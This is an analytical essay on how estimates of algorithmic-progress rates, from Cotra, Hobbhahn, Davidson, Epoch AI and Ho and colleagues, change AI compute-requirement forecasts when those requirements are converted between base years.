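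The re-estimate shows that image-recognition data did not require Cotra's rates. From 2020 to 2022, the re-estimated halving time of nine months gives a conversion factor of 0.81 OOM, Hernandez and Brown's 16 months gives 0.45, and Cotra's two years gives 0.30. About 70% of the gap between 0.81 and 0.30 comes from how Hernandez and Brown measured progress, and 30% from Cotra's decision to lengthen their halving time. For the lifetime anchor, which has a halving time of three and a half years, her adjustment accounts for nearly half of the gap.

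Ho and colleagues cite work that had also found comparable rates in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error in a game or simulation. The amount of experience needed to reach a fixed score halved every 5 to 18 months. This is only indirect evidence for a faster rate, because a method that learns from less experience can use more FLOP on each piece of it.

### Cotra's revision of August 2022

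In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She gave seven reasons in rough order of importance, and the fourth involved the rate of algorithmic progress. She had forecast algorithms, hardware and spending with simple trend lines, and now wanted to tie progress to investment in research. She expected faster progress than her trend lines implied, because profitable AI products would raise that investment and AI systems might automate parts of the research. She did not give a new halving time or say how many of the ten years this reason accounted for.

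She revised her timelines mainly because she changed the capability she was forecasting. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost all the work of people who work remotely, especially scientists. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, and that a model trained on short tasks might be able to do it. An easier target lowers the training requirement, but the requirement is still measured in 2020 FLOP. A forecaster who read the drop as two years of algorithmic progress would infer a rate that is much too fast.

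Cotra also raised her estimate of the FLOP that a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the reasons: newer chips were two to three times more powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and training runs used about half of a chip's capacity, not the third she had assumed. This correction is larger than the fall in requirements implied by her halving times for 2020 to 2022, but it concerns prices and so does not belong in the conversion factor.

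One advance in methods raised Cotra's compute requirement. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that language models use compute most efficiently when training data grows in proportion to model size, while Cotra had assumed that data grows with size to the power 0.8. Her method fixes the model's size from estimates of the brain and then calculates how much data such a model needs, so the new result implied more data and more FLOP. As a commenter pointed out, the same discovery lowers the FLOP needed for a fixed level of performance. The conversion formula describes only the fixed-performance case, so it can mislead when a requirement starts from a fixed model size.

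Another commenter had heard, from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI among others, that recent data suggested efficiency was doubling every year, and asked whether Cotra still assumed two and a half years. Someone else replied that Hernandez and Brown seemed to be the only source and that their results showed clearly faster progress than Cotra assumed, but somewhat agreed with her reasons for caution. The one-year figure was hearsay, with no published measurement behind it. It would mean that efficiency grew by a factor of 4 between 2020 and 2022, compared with 1.7 for a doubling time of two and a half years.

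### Hobbhahn's rates and the objection to fixed values

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model with his own inputs. His best guess for the halving time was 1.3 to 1.6 years, and his aggressive version used 1 to 1.3 years. He argued that transformers were improving faster than vision models and that AI was starting to speed up its own development. He also argued that Cotra had ignored "software for hardware", his term for compilers, libraries and the software around specialised chips.

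His best guess is close to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months without Cotra's adjustment, and even his aggressive range is slower than nine months. Adding "software for hardware" to the rate also risks counting it twice. Cotra had already raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar because training runs were using more of each chip's capacity, which is partly a matter of better software. A forecaster should count this gain in either the price of compute or the rate of algorithmic progress.

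With his best-guess inputs, the median date moved from about 2052 to about 2036, partly because he cut the size of the required model, relative to the brain, by 1.5 OOM and gave less weight to the genome and evolution anchors. For a 2022 baseline, the size change matters far more than the rate, since his fastest best-guess rate lowers the requirement by only 0.16 OOM more than a two-year halving time does. By 2036 that difference would be 1.3 OOM, nearly as large as the size change. If Cotra's ceiling of 3 OOM for the medium-horizon hypothesis still applied, the 2036 difference would be about 0.6 OOM.

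Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident, because it treated the halving times for compute prices and algorithms as fixed values when they should be "distributions that change over time". A fixed value can also bias the result, because the conversion factor depends on the inverse of the halving time. Suppose a forecaster thinks 4 months and 25 months are equally likely. The average halving time is 14.5 months, which gives 0.50 OOM from 2020 to 2022. But converting each halving time separately gives 1.81 and 0.29 OOM, which average 1.05 OOM.

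His own version of the model had the same problem, since it still used single values, but he widened his personal forecast by judgement, to a median of 2041. Astral Codex Ten credits him with the objection and suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis on full distributions would have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Hobbhahn later wrote that even his aggressive version had become too conservative and that his median was now 2030 or earlier. He also withdrew his one argument for longer timelines, that hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra expected.

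### What superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks. One question asked how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. Just over 30 superforecasters answered, and Hadshar calculated that their median answers implied a halving time of 1.6 years between those dates.

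The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years was shorter than Cotra's two to three and a half years, although they were more conservative than she was on hardware prices and spending. The comparison is loose because they were predicting progress on one narrow benchmark over six years, while Cotra was predicting progress on a transformative model from 2025 to 2100 and had lengthened her halving times to allow for that. To adjust for this, Hadshar guessed that Cotra had multiplied her halving times by about 1.7. Multiplying the superforecasters' 1.6 years by 1.7 gives 2.72 years, which is within Cotra's range.

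The faster rate (1.6 years instead of 2.72) did not significantly change the output of Cotra's model. With the superforecasters' median inputs, the probability that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, mostly because they expected spending to grow more slowly (doubling every 8.4 years, against Cotra's 2.5) and compute prices to fall more slowly (halving every 4.1 years, against 2.5).

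The forecast is weak evidence about 2020 to 2022 because it concerns later years and some teams expected progress to slow. Those teams argued that researchers had turned to building very large models and that image classifiers might be approaching a hard lower limit on compute.

### How far apart the 2022 baselines are

The table converts each rate into a factor for 2020 to 2022 and applies that factor to 3e34 FLOP, Cotra's median for the medium-horizon hypothesis. The superforecasters' rate is for 2024–2030, so the rows that apply it to 2020–2022 are only illustrative.

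| Rate | Halving time | 2020 to 2022 | 3e34 in 2022 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest | 3.5 years | 0.17 OOM (1.5×) | 2.0e34 |
| Superforecasters, adjusted | 2.72 years | 0.22 OOM (1.7×) | 1.8e34 |
| Cotra, fastest | 2 years | 0.30 OOM (2.0×) | 1.5e34 |
| Superforecasters, unadjusted | 1.6 years | 0.38 OOM (2.4×) | 1.3e34 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 1.3–1.6 years | 0.38–0.46 OOM (2.4–2.9×) | 1.0e34–1.3e34 |
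| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 0.45 OOM (2.8×) | 1.1e34 |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | 1–1.3 years | 0.46–0.60 OOM (2.9–4.0×) | 7.5e33–1.0e34 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, mean | 8.95 months | 0.81 OOM (6.4×) | 4.7e33 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 95% interval | 3.55–25.4 months | 0.28–2.04 OOM (1.9–108×) | 2.8e32–1.6e34 |

The central values run from 0.17 to 0.81 OOM, so the 2022 baselines differ by at most a factor of about 4.3. The 95% interval of the vision re-estimate is much wider, spanning about 1.75 OOM. Its slow end is close to Cotra's two-year rate, and its fast end gives a 2022 requirement more than 50 times lower than hers.

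## 2023: The takeoff speeds model moves the base year to 2022

Cotra and Hobbhahn each chose a halving time for algorithmic progress directly. Tom Davidson's 2023 model calculates the rate from research spending and varies it widely in simulations, which answers much of Hobbhahn's objection to fixed values. His default settings still imply that training requirements halve only about every three years, because he kept Cotra's discount on the ImageNet result. Davidson gives the model's central training requirement as 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but the interactive web version labels the same number as 2022 algorithms.

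### Software as the product of research

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how long the world would take to get from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. It expresses the difficulty of both milestones as the compute needed to train such systems with 2020 algorithms. It measures training runs in the same unit, as effective compute, so its software multiplier in any year is the conversion factor K from 2020 to that year.

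Where Cotra had extended a trend line for software, Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, which economists use to describe research where each advance takes more effort than the one before:

K = (R_t / R_0)^r

g(K) = r × g(R)

R is cumulative research spending after inflation, g is a growth rate, and the returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when R doubles. At Davidson's central value of r = 1.25, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 6.3 times as much cumulative research, and each doubling takes 1.7 times as much research as the last.

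A single halving time therefore applies only while research spending grows at a steady rate. In the model, r also falls as software approaches a physical ceiling, which slows progress in the long run.

### The rate that the defaults imply

In the interactive version, research inputs to software grow by default at about 18% a year plus population growth, roughly 19% in total. Multiplying by 1.25 gives software growth of about 24% a year. Davidson's growth rates are instantaneous, so a year of 24% growth multiplies software by e^0.24, or about 1.27, and the requirement halves every 2.9 years. If the 19% is read as an ordinary annual increase, software multiplies by 1.24 a year and the requirement halves every 3.2 years.

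In the report itself, inputs grow slightly faster. Davidson estimated that they had recently grown 20% a year and expected 25% once investors "wake up" to the economic potential of AI, which the model assumes will happen when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. These growth rates give halving times of 2.8 and 2.2 years. Open Philanthropy's published summary gives a halving time of 30 months, which is between the two.

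The simulations also show slow software progress in the early years. Ten years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time of software is 2.9 years. It falls to 2.4 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two to go, and 0.2 years in the final year, as investment rises and AI systems do more of the research. The median date for full automation is 2043, so 2020 to 2025 is in the slow period of a typical simulation.

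### Where the returns parameter comes from

To estimate r, Davidson needed the growth of software and the growth of the research behind it. For software he used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which is an instantaneous growth rate of 52% a year. He described it as a fall in the compute needed to run a model, but Hernandez and Brown had measured training compute. For research he used a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who had counted the researchers who published in three subfields and weighted them by scientists' salaries in their countries. After adjusting for inflation, Davidson got growth rates of 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in a subfield that works with graphs. He thought all three were probably too high.

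Dividing 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson then halved it to 1.25, to match Cotra's discount.

The research data have almost no effect on a conversion between past base years. Davidson divided by research growth of 20% to find r, and the model multiplies r by about 20% to get software growth, so the research growth estimate cancels. That leaves half of 52%, or 26% a year, which is a halving every 32 months. If he had used 42% for research growth, r would have been about 0.6 after he halved it, and software would still have grown 26% a year. For 2020 to 2022, the model therefore reproduces Cotra's judgement about ImageNet and adds no independent evidence. The growth model makes a difference only when research spending speeds up or slows down relative to its recent trend.

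The halving of r therefore determines the conversion factor. Davidson repeated Cotra's argument that ImageNet is an easier target to optimise for, and added that people may be measuring progress in the areas where it is fastest. He also gave reasons against halving r. Some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so the compute requirement for a very large model may be falling faster than the requirement for an image classifier. Other benchmarks showed gains as fast as ImageNet or faster, and people he spoke to thought that language models were improving faster still. He nevertheless followed Cotra in halving r, and the Open Philanthropy summary calls the result "conservative".

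He estimated that leaving r at 2.5 would bring AGI (AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks) forward by about three years. In the simulations r varies from 0.8 to 5, which corresponds to halving times from 4.3 years down to 8.3 months if research grows 20% a year. Half of the draws lie above 1.25, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about one in four has an r above 2.5. That is before Davidson discards the draws that imply AI can already automate a noticeable share of the economy. Fewer than 3% of draws are as fast as Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month estimate for computer vision.

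### Faster rates in the same work

Davidson used several other rates outside the model's defaults. The Open Philanthropy summary says that AI software is "already doubling roughly every year", as part of an argument that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. To estimate how much research a doubling takes, he assumed a doubling every two years. When he compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, which came out about 15 months apart, he assumed that better algorithms had contributed a factor of about 3. That implies a halving time of nine to ten months. The model's default rate would give a factor of only about 1.3 over the same period.

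The table converts each rate into factors from 2020, treating it as constant over the whole period.

| Where the rate appears | Halving time | 2020 to 2022 | 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace of AI software | 12 months | 0.60 OOM (4.0×) | 1.51 OOM (32×) |
| Example of ten 2020 FLOP to one 2025 FLOP | 18 months | 0.40 OOM (2.5×) | 1.00 OOM (10×) |
| Estimate of research needed per doubling | 24 months | 0.30 OOM (2.0×) | 0.75 OOM (5.7×) |
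| Research growing 25% a year | 27 months | 0.27 OOM (1.9×) | 0.68 OOM (4.8×) |
| Stated assumption | 30 months | 0.24 OOM (1.7×) | 0.60 OOM (4.0×) |
| Research growing 20% a year | 33 months | 0.22 OOM (1.6×) | 0.54 OOM (3.5×) |
| Defaults of the interactive version | 35 months | 0.21 OOM (1.6×) | 0.52 OOM (3.3×) |

These rates do not all describe the same thing. Davidson justified the slower default by arguing that a yearly doubling may be right for AI methods in general but too fast for the methods that would train AGI. This reasoning is weaker for the argument about superintelligence, because by then the relevant software is the software that trains AGI.

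The example of ten 2020 FLOP to one 2025 FLOP uses a conversion factor three times as large as the interactive defaults give. Software has to grow 46% a year to gain a factor of ten in five years. If research grows 20% a year, that requires an r of 2.3, close to the 2.5 that Davidson used before he halved it. With the halved r, even 25% research growth from 2020 to 2025 would give a factor of less than 5. Using the example as the model's rate would convert 1e36 in 2020 FLOP to 1e35 in 2025 FLOP, whereas the defaults give 3.0e35.

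### One requirement, two labels

Davidson's compute requirement for AGI comes from Cotra, whose best-guess median across all six hypotheses was about 1e35 FLOP for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson raised this to 1e36 because he thought AGI would be harder to train than transformative AI. He also cut from 10% to 4% the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution used. He did not convert the figure to a later base year, which would have lowered it. The 1e36 is in 2020 FLOP, as his report, its summary and the online post that introduced it all state.

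The results page of the interactive version nevertheless describes the median as about 1e36 FLOP "using 2022 algorithms". This is the same number given for 2020 algorithms, so one of the two labels must be wrong. The 2020 label is consistent with the figure's derivation from Cotra's. The size of the error depends on how much algorithms improved between 2020 and 2022.

| Halving time | 2020 to 2022 | 1e36 in 2020 FLOP, as 2022 FLOP | 1e36 in 2022 FLOP, as 2020 FLOP | Delay to the forecast |
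|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.20 OOM (1.6×) | 6.3e35 | 1.6e36 | 7 months |
| 16 months | 0.45 OOM (2.8×) | 3.5e35 | 2.8e36 | 12 months |
| 8 months | 0.90 OOM (8.0×) | 1.3e35 | 8.0e36 | 16 months |

The last column applies to a forecaster who takes the 2022 label literally and starts counting software progress in 2022. It assumes that spending on training runs and FLOP per dollar each grow 28% a year, which is Davidson's reading of Cotra's forecast for the early years. The delay is always shorter than two years, because the forecaster leaves out two years of software progress while spending keeps growing and hardware keeps improving.

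The mislabelling makes little difference at Davidson's own rate of algorithmic progress. When he ran the simulations with a median requirement of 1e31 instead of 1e36, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, or about two years for each order of magnitude (OOM). On that scale, 0.2 OOM shifts the date by about five months, a small fraction of the uncertainty in a model whose 10th percentile is around 2030 and whose 90th is 2100 or later. At an eight-month halving time, the mislabelling amounts to 0.9 OOM, almost the whole order of magnitude that Davidson added for the difference between transformative AI and AGI.

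Davidson treats 2020 and 2022 algorithms as interchangeable elsewhere in the report. He measured the distance from current AI to AGI by comparing the 1e36 requirement with PaLM's training run of about 3e24 FLOP, a gap of 11.5 OOM, which he rounded to 12. But PaLM's developers used 2022 methods, so the run was larger than 3e24 when measured in 2020 FLOP. This shrinks the gap to 11.3 OOM with a three-year halving time and to 10.6 with an eight-month one. He made the same substitution when he described a 300-fold scale-up of the best current AI as 1e27 effective FLOP, since 300 times PaLM's physical compute is already 9e26 without any adjustment for better algorithms. These shortcuts were reasonable with a halving time of about three years, but they cause larger errors if the model is rerun with a shorter one.

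### Barnett's estimate with 2022 and 2023 algorithms

In 2023, other forecasters published compute requirements with later base years. Matthew Barnett, who developed the Direct Approach with Besiroglu, put his central estimate for transformative AI between 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and considered 1e40 FLOP a reasonable hard upper bound. Another of his estimates that year had a median of 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of about 3 OOM.

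The Direct Approach starts from a scaling law for language models rather than from the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu used the error that the law predicts for a model imitating human text to calculate how much text a judge would need to see to tell the model's output from a human expert's. If the judge would need a whole scientific paper or more, the model can in effect write the paper, and the compute for such a model is their requirement. They regarded it as a soft upper bound, because a developer may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text.

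Barnett's figures look far lower than Cotra's and Davidson's partly because the base years differ. The table puts all of them in 2022 FLOP.

| Estimate | As published | In 2022 FLOP, 3-year halving | 16-month halving | 8-month halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI | 1e35 (2020) | 6.3e34 | 3.5e34 | 1.3e34 |
| Davidson, AGI | 1e36 (2020) | 6.3e35 | 3.5e35 | 1.3e35 |
| Davidson, with the 2022 label | 1e36 (2022) | 1e36 | 1e36 | 1e36 |
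| Barnett, central range | 1e30–1e35 (2022) | 1e30–1e35 | 1e30–1e35 | 1e30–1e35 |
| Barnett, median | 1e32 (2023) | 1.3e32 | 1.7e32 | 2.8e32 |

Cotra's published median is 3 OOM above Barnett's 1e32. In a common base year, the gap is 2.7 OOM with a three-year halving time and 1.6 OOM with an eight-month one. At the faster rate, nearly half of the published gap comes from comparing 2020 FLOP with 2023 FLOP, rather than from disagreement about the difficulty of transformative AI. Cotra's original 1e35 is at the very top of Barnett's central range, and her converted figure is inside that range at every rate in the table. Davidson's 1e36 is above the range at all three rates, mainly because he added an order of magnitude for AGI.

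### Epoch AI's 2023 input

In 2023, Epoch AI built an interactive forecast based on the Direct Approach. Like Davidson's model, it multiplies physical compute by an efficiency factor, but it extrapolates trends instead of modelling the research process. Its baseline for algorithmic progress is Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time for computer vision, entered as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 0.78.

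The forecast then multiplies the baseline by a "domain transfer multiplier", which represents how much faster or slower progress toward transformative AI is than progress in computer vision. The values came from a poll of the institute's staff. The median is 0.66, with about a 20% chance of a value above 1, meaning faster progress than in vision. Like Cotra's lengthened halving times and Davidson's halved r, the multiplier adjusts a measured rate of progress. Its median cuts the rate by a third, compared with Davidson's half, and the measured rate is much faster to begin with. With both inputs at their central values, progress is about 0.27 OOM a year and the requirement halves every 14 months. From 2022 to 2025 that gives a conversion factor of 0.80 OOM (6.3×), compared with 0.31 OOM (2.0×) from Davidson's defaults.

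The baseline changed twice in 2023. Until July it came from a staff poll, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year. The institute then switched to the vision estimate, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.65, and raised that estimate in October. The technical appendix still lists a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.156, which has the same 80% interval as the poll. Its numbers give progress of about 0.37 OOM a year after the multiplier, so the requirement halves every ten months. Rebuilding the forecast from the appendix gives a 2022-to-2025 factor of about 1.1 OOM, or 12×, twice the factor from the main text.

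The forecast's own base year is also ambiguous. According to a note, the requirement assumes 2023 algorithms, but the appendix counts algorithmic progress from 2022. By 2023 the efficiency factor already includes a year of growth, so comparing it with a requirement in 2023 FLOP counts that year twice. The error is 0.27 OOM (a factor of about 1.8) at the main text's rate and 0.37 OOM (about 2.3) at the appendix's. It makes transformative AI look closer, whereas the 2022 label on Davidson's 1e36 makes AGI look further away.

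Another adjustment in the same forecast is much larger. Because the Direct Approach yields an upper bound, Epoch AI reduced the gap between each requirement and 1e25 FLOP (roughly the largest training run of the time) to five-sevenths of its size, measured in orders of magnitude. A requirement of 1e32 FLOP becomes 1e30. At the forecast's central rate, algorithmic progress would take about seven and a half years to lower the requirement that much.

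## 2024: Language models and the eight-month halving time

Almost every rate that forecasters used up to 2023 came from image classifiers. In March 2024 Ho and colleagues, a group mostly from Epoch AI and MIT, published the eight-month halving time, measured on language models from 2012 to 2023. Language models are much closer to the systems in the forecasts. The study was published twice, and the second version gave a much wider uncertainty range for the headline estimate.

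### Scores on three old text collections

Ho and colleagues searched the literature for language models tested on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. The WikiText collections consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older body of English text. Researchers have used all three for many years, so a recurrent network from 2012 and a large transformer from 2022 can have scores on the same text.

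The search produced about 410 models from 226 papers, and Ho and colleagues tested another 25 themselves. Only about 231 models had the score, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the method needs. The team then kept at most three models per paper, which removed roughly 50 more. One paper had supplied 14 models, and counting them all would have treated one set of methods as 14 separate observations.

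The score is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss L is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Most papers report perplexity, and scaling laws predict its logarithm, L.

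### From scores to a halving time

Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other terms are the extra loss from having only N parameters and only D tokens of training text. Replacing N and D with the effective quantities N_eff and D_eff makes both of these terms shrink with the publication date Y:

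L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

The growth rates are a = α_year / α for parameters and b = β_year / β for data, and the halving time in years is:

h = ln 2 / (a + b)

Dividing the yearly coefficients by the scaling exponents converts years of progress into compute. In the final version of the study, β is 0.030 and β_year is 0.038. Doubling the training data therefore lowers the data term by about 2%, while a year of progress lowers it by almost 4%, so a year is worth about 1.8 doublings of data. At these fitted values, effective data doubles every 6.6 months. Effective compute doubles at the same rate because the yearly term for parameters is close to zero.

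Almost all of the measured progress thus appears as better use of data, but this split is unreliable. Neither yearly term is statistically significant individually, and when the fit raises one it tends to lower the other. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, by Anson Ho, adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain from data to parameters, while the total, which is all a base-year conversion needs, was much more stable.

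### Ninety specifications

Many other equations could describe the data, so Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions. They wrote 15 equations and fitted each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Some equations allowed for progress only in parameters or only in data. Others gave each benchmark its own coefficients, gave transformers their own exponents, or let the exponents change over time.

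They tested each version of the equation by fitting it to all models but one, predicting the missing model's score, and repeating this for every model. Their preferred version has separate constants for each benchmark, a single rate of progress and no E, which they could not estimate precisely from their data. It explains about 91% of the variation in the left-out scores. Another version predicted slightly better, but it has a different rate for each benchmark, and they wanted a single rate.

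The comparison gives good evidence that methods improved, because equations with no progress over time had an average squared error of about 0.063 on the left-out scores, against about 0.047 for the preferred equation. The evidence about how fast they improved is much weaker, because equations with quite different halving times predicted the scores almost equally well.

Ho and colleagues also rejected halving times of one to five months, which came from an equation that uses only total compute and ignores how a developer divides it between parameters and data. That equation implies that a model with a single parameter, trained on 1e24 tokens, would perform as well as one with 1e12 parameters trained on 1e12 tokens. Its predictions were also far worse than those of the other equations that include algorithmic progress.

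### Why the interval widened

In the March 2024 version, the preferred equation gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI's summary rounds these to 8 months and 5 to 14 months. In the version that appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues still estimate a halving time of about eight months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

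The 5-to-14-month interval in the March abstract comes from the preferred equation alone, while the 2-to-22-month interval in the later abstract pools the estimates from all the equations. The March version already contained a pooled estimate, of 7.8 months with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6, but it was not in the abstract. The later pooled estimate is 7.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 and a 95% interval of 0.9 to 24.6. The pooled 95% interval therefore widened much less than the abstracts suggest.

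Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the remaining change. They corrected errors after reviewing their data again, and they changed their pooling method. The March version pooled the ten best combinations of equation and regularisation strength, so the same equation could appear several times. The later version includes each equation once, at its best regularisation strength, which better represents the disagreement between equations.

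The corrections moved the preferred equation's median halving time from 8.4 months to 6.1, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The headline stayed at eight months because it now describes the pooled estimate. For 2020 to 2025, the headline figure implies a factor of 181 and the preferred equation's median implies about 900, a fivefold difference from the same study.

Parker Whitfill later found an error in the study's code, but according to an Epoch AI essay it did not change the numbers very much. The essay gives the result as 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times, and says the interval is wider than the original because Epoch AI recalculated it on updated data. These rates correspond to a halving time of 7.6 months, with an interval of 2 to 20.5 months. The ends are so close to those of the NeurIPS interval that the essay is probably restating that interval as a yearly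 rate, in which case the 95% label should be 90%.

### Conversion factors at the centre and at both ends

The table converts each estimate between the three base years. Each cell gives the central factor in OOM, with the slow and fast ends of the interval in brackets.

| Estimate | Halving time in months | 2020 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 | 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred equation (95%) | 8.4 (14.3 to 4.5) | 0.86 (0.51 to 1.61) | 1.29 (0.76 to 2.41) | 2.15 (1.26 to 4.01) |
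| March 2024, pooled (95%) | 7.8 (17.6 to 1.5) | 0.93 (0.41 to 4.82) | 1.39 (0.62 to 7.22) | 2.32 (1.03 to 12.04) |
| NeurIPS, preferred equation (90%) | 6.1 (11.3 to 3.3) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.19) | 1.78 (0.96 to 3.28) | 2.96 (1.60 to 5.47) |
| NeurIPS, pooled (90%) | 7.5 (22.5 to 1.7) | 0.96 (0.32 to 4.25) | 1.44 (0.48 to 6.37) | 2.41 (0.80 to 10.62) |
| NeurIPS abstract, rounded (90%) | 8 (22 to 2) | 0.90 (0.33 to 3.61) | 1.35 (0.49 to 5.42) | 2.26 (0.82 to 9.03) |
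| Epoch AI's later yearly rates | 7.6 (20.5 to 2) | 0.95 (0.35 to 3.61) | 1.43 (0.53 to 5.42) | 2.39 (0.88 to 9.03) |

The central values differ little between versions, apart from the NeurIPS preferred equation, but the ends of the intervals differ a great deal. With the rounded NeurIPS interval, converting 2020 FLOP to 2025 FLOP means dividing by somewhere between 6.6 and about a billion. A requirement of 1e34 in 2020 FLOP becomes 5.5e31 in 2025 FLOP at the central value, 1.5e33 at the slow end and about 9e24 at the fast end, which is less than four times the compute used to train PaLM in 2022.

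The short end of the interval is less believable than the long end. If requirements had halved every two months from 2014 to 2023, they would have fallen by 16 OOM, and a model trained with 1e22 FLOP in 2023 would match one trained with 1e38 FLOP and 2014 methods. Ho and colleagues never observed a saving of even 4 OOM, and they say there is reason to doubt the very short halving times.

A 22-month halving time has the opposite problem, giving only a 30-fold gain over those nine years. Hernandez and Brown had measured a 61-fold saving in machine translation in three years, though they compared only one pair of systems. Still, 22 months is far easier to reconcile with the data than two months, and it gives almost the same conversion as the two-year halving time that Cotra used for three of her hypotheses.

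### Comparisons at a fixed performance level

Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method that needs no scaling law. They picked a well-known model, found later models with about the same perplexity, and fitted a line to the decline in compute. In the March version, the halving time was 14.9 months for matching Megatron-LM (a 2019 Nvidia model), 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher (a 2021 DeepMind model). In the NeurIPS version, the Megatron-LM figure was 11.7 months, and the other comparison, with the transformer variant ALiBi, gave 16.6.

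Both later figures are slower than the slowest value in the preferred equation's 90% interval, though they fall within the pooled one. They convert to 1.1 to 1.5 OOM between 2020 and 2025, a factor of 12 to 35. Ho and colleagues did not rely on this method because only a few models qualify for each line and the answer depends heavily on which model they choose as the reference. But these lines use models from 2019 to 2023, which are closer than the full dataset to the years the conversion covers. That is a reason to lean toward the slower half of the interval.

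By contrast, the variations on the preferred equation shorten the estimated halving time. Adjusting for vocabulary size gives a median of 5.5 months, adding a floor E gives 5.4, and allowing for correlation between models from the same paper gives 4.5. The method of counting training data has a larger effect. The main estimate uses the size of the training set, but some developers train on the same text many times. Counting tokens again on each pass gives a median of 3.0 months if Ho and colleagues drop the models with an unknown number of passes. If they assume one pass for those models, the median is 1.7 months and the interval includes negative values, so the estimated progress is not statistically significant. All of these medians are shorter than the eight months in the abstract.

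### Whether better labs choose more data

The study's equation treats all developers as having equally good methods on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this can bias the estimate in either direction. Developers see how good their methods are before they decide how much data and compute to use, so the amount of data depends on the quality of the methods.

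If the developers with the best methods also tend to have the largest datasets, the fit attributes some of the gain from better methods to data, so it overstates the value of data and understates algorithmic progress. If instead a developer with better methods can release the leading model with a modest dataset, while its rivals have to make up for worse methods with more data, the fit understates the value of data and overstates progress.

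Whitfill simulated this using the study's actual dataset sizes and dates and a true progress rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. A rate of 93% gives a halving time of about nine months when the true one is about 18, so a conversion from 2020 to 2025 would come out at 2.0 OOM instead of 1.0. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors too seriously, because they depend on how much the quality of methods is assumed to vary.

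He also roughly estimated the bias. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' March version. Since the rate of progress is β_year / β, an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. The true halving time would then be more than six years, longer than any Cotra used, and the 2020-to-2025 factor would be only 1.7. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

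The ninefold figure is less secure than the general argument, and Whitfill called it "very much a first-pass argument". The exponent of 0.37 comes from an equation with a floor E, which the preferred equation lacks. Leaving out a floor makes β look smaller, but it also shrinks β_year by about the same proportion, so their ratio barely changes. Ho and colleagues explained the small exponent differently. About 80% of their models used between 4e17 and 1e22 FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. They also tried adding a floor and got nearly the same exponents, though they regard their estimates of the floor as poor.

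Whitfill's general point applies to almost any estimate from published models, including Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time for image classifiers. Its closeness to the eight months estimated for language models is therefore weak support for either figure, because both studies use the same kind of data and make the same assumption, and Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

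### What perplexity on old benchmarks can hide

Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Some changes in how researchers prepare text have effects at least as large. Undoing the formatting quirks of WikiText-103 lowered perplexity by about 10%, and switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30% in one older network. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training mix took one model's perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to almost four years of progress at the estimated rate. Ho and colleagues expect most such differences to act as noise or a one-time shift, and they think changes in evaluation are too small to explain their estimated gains.

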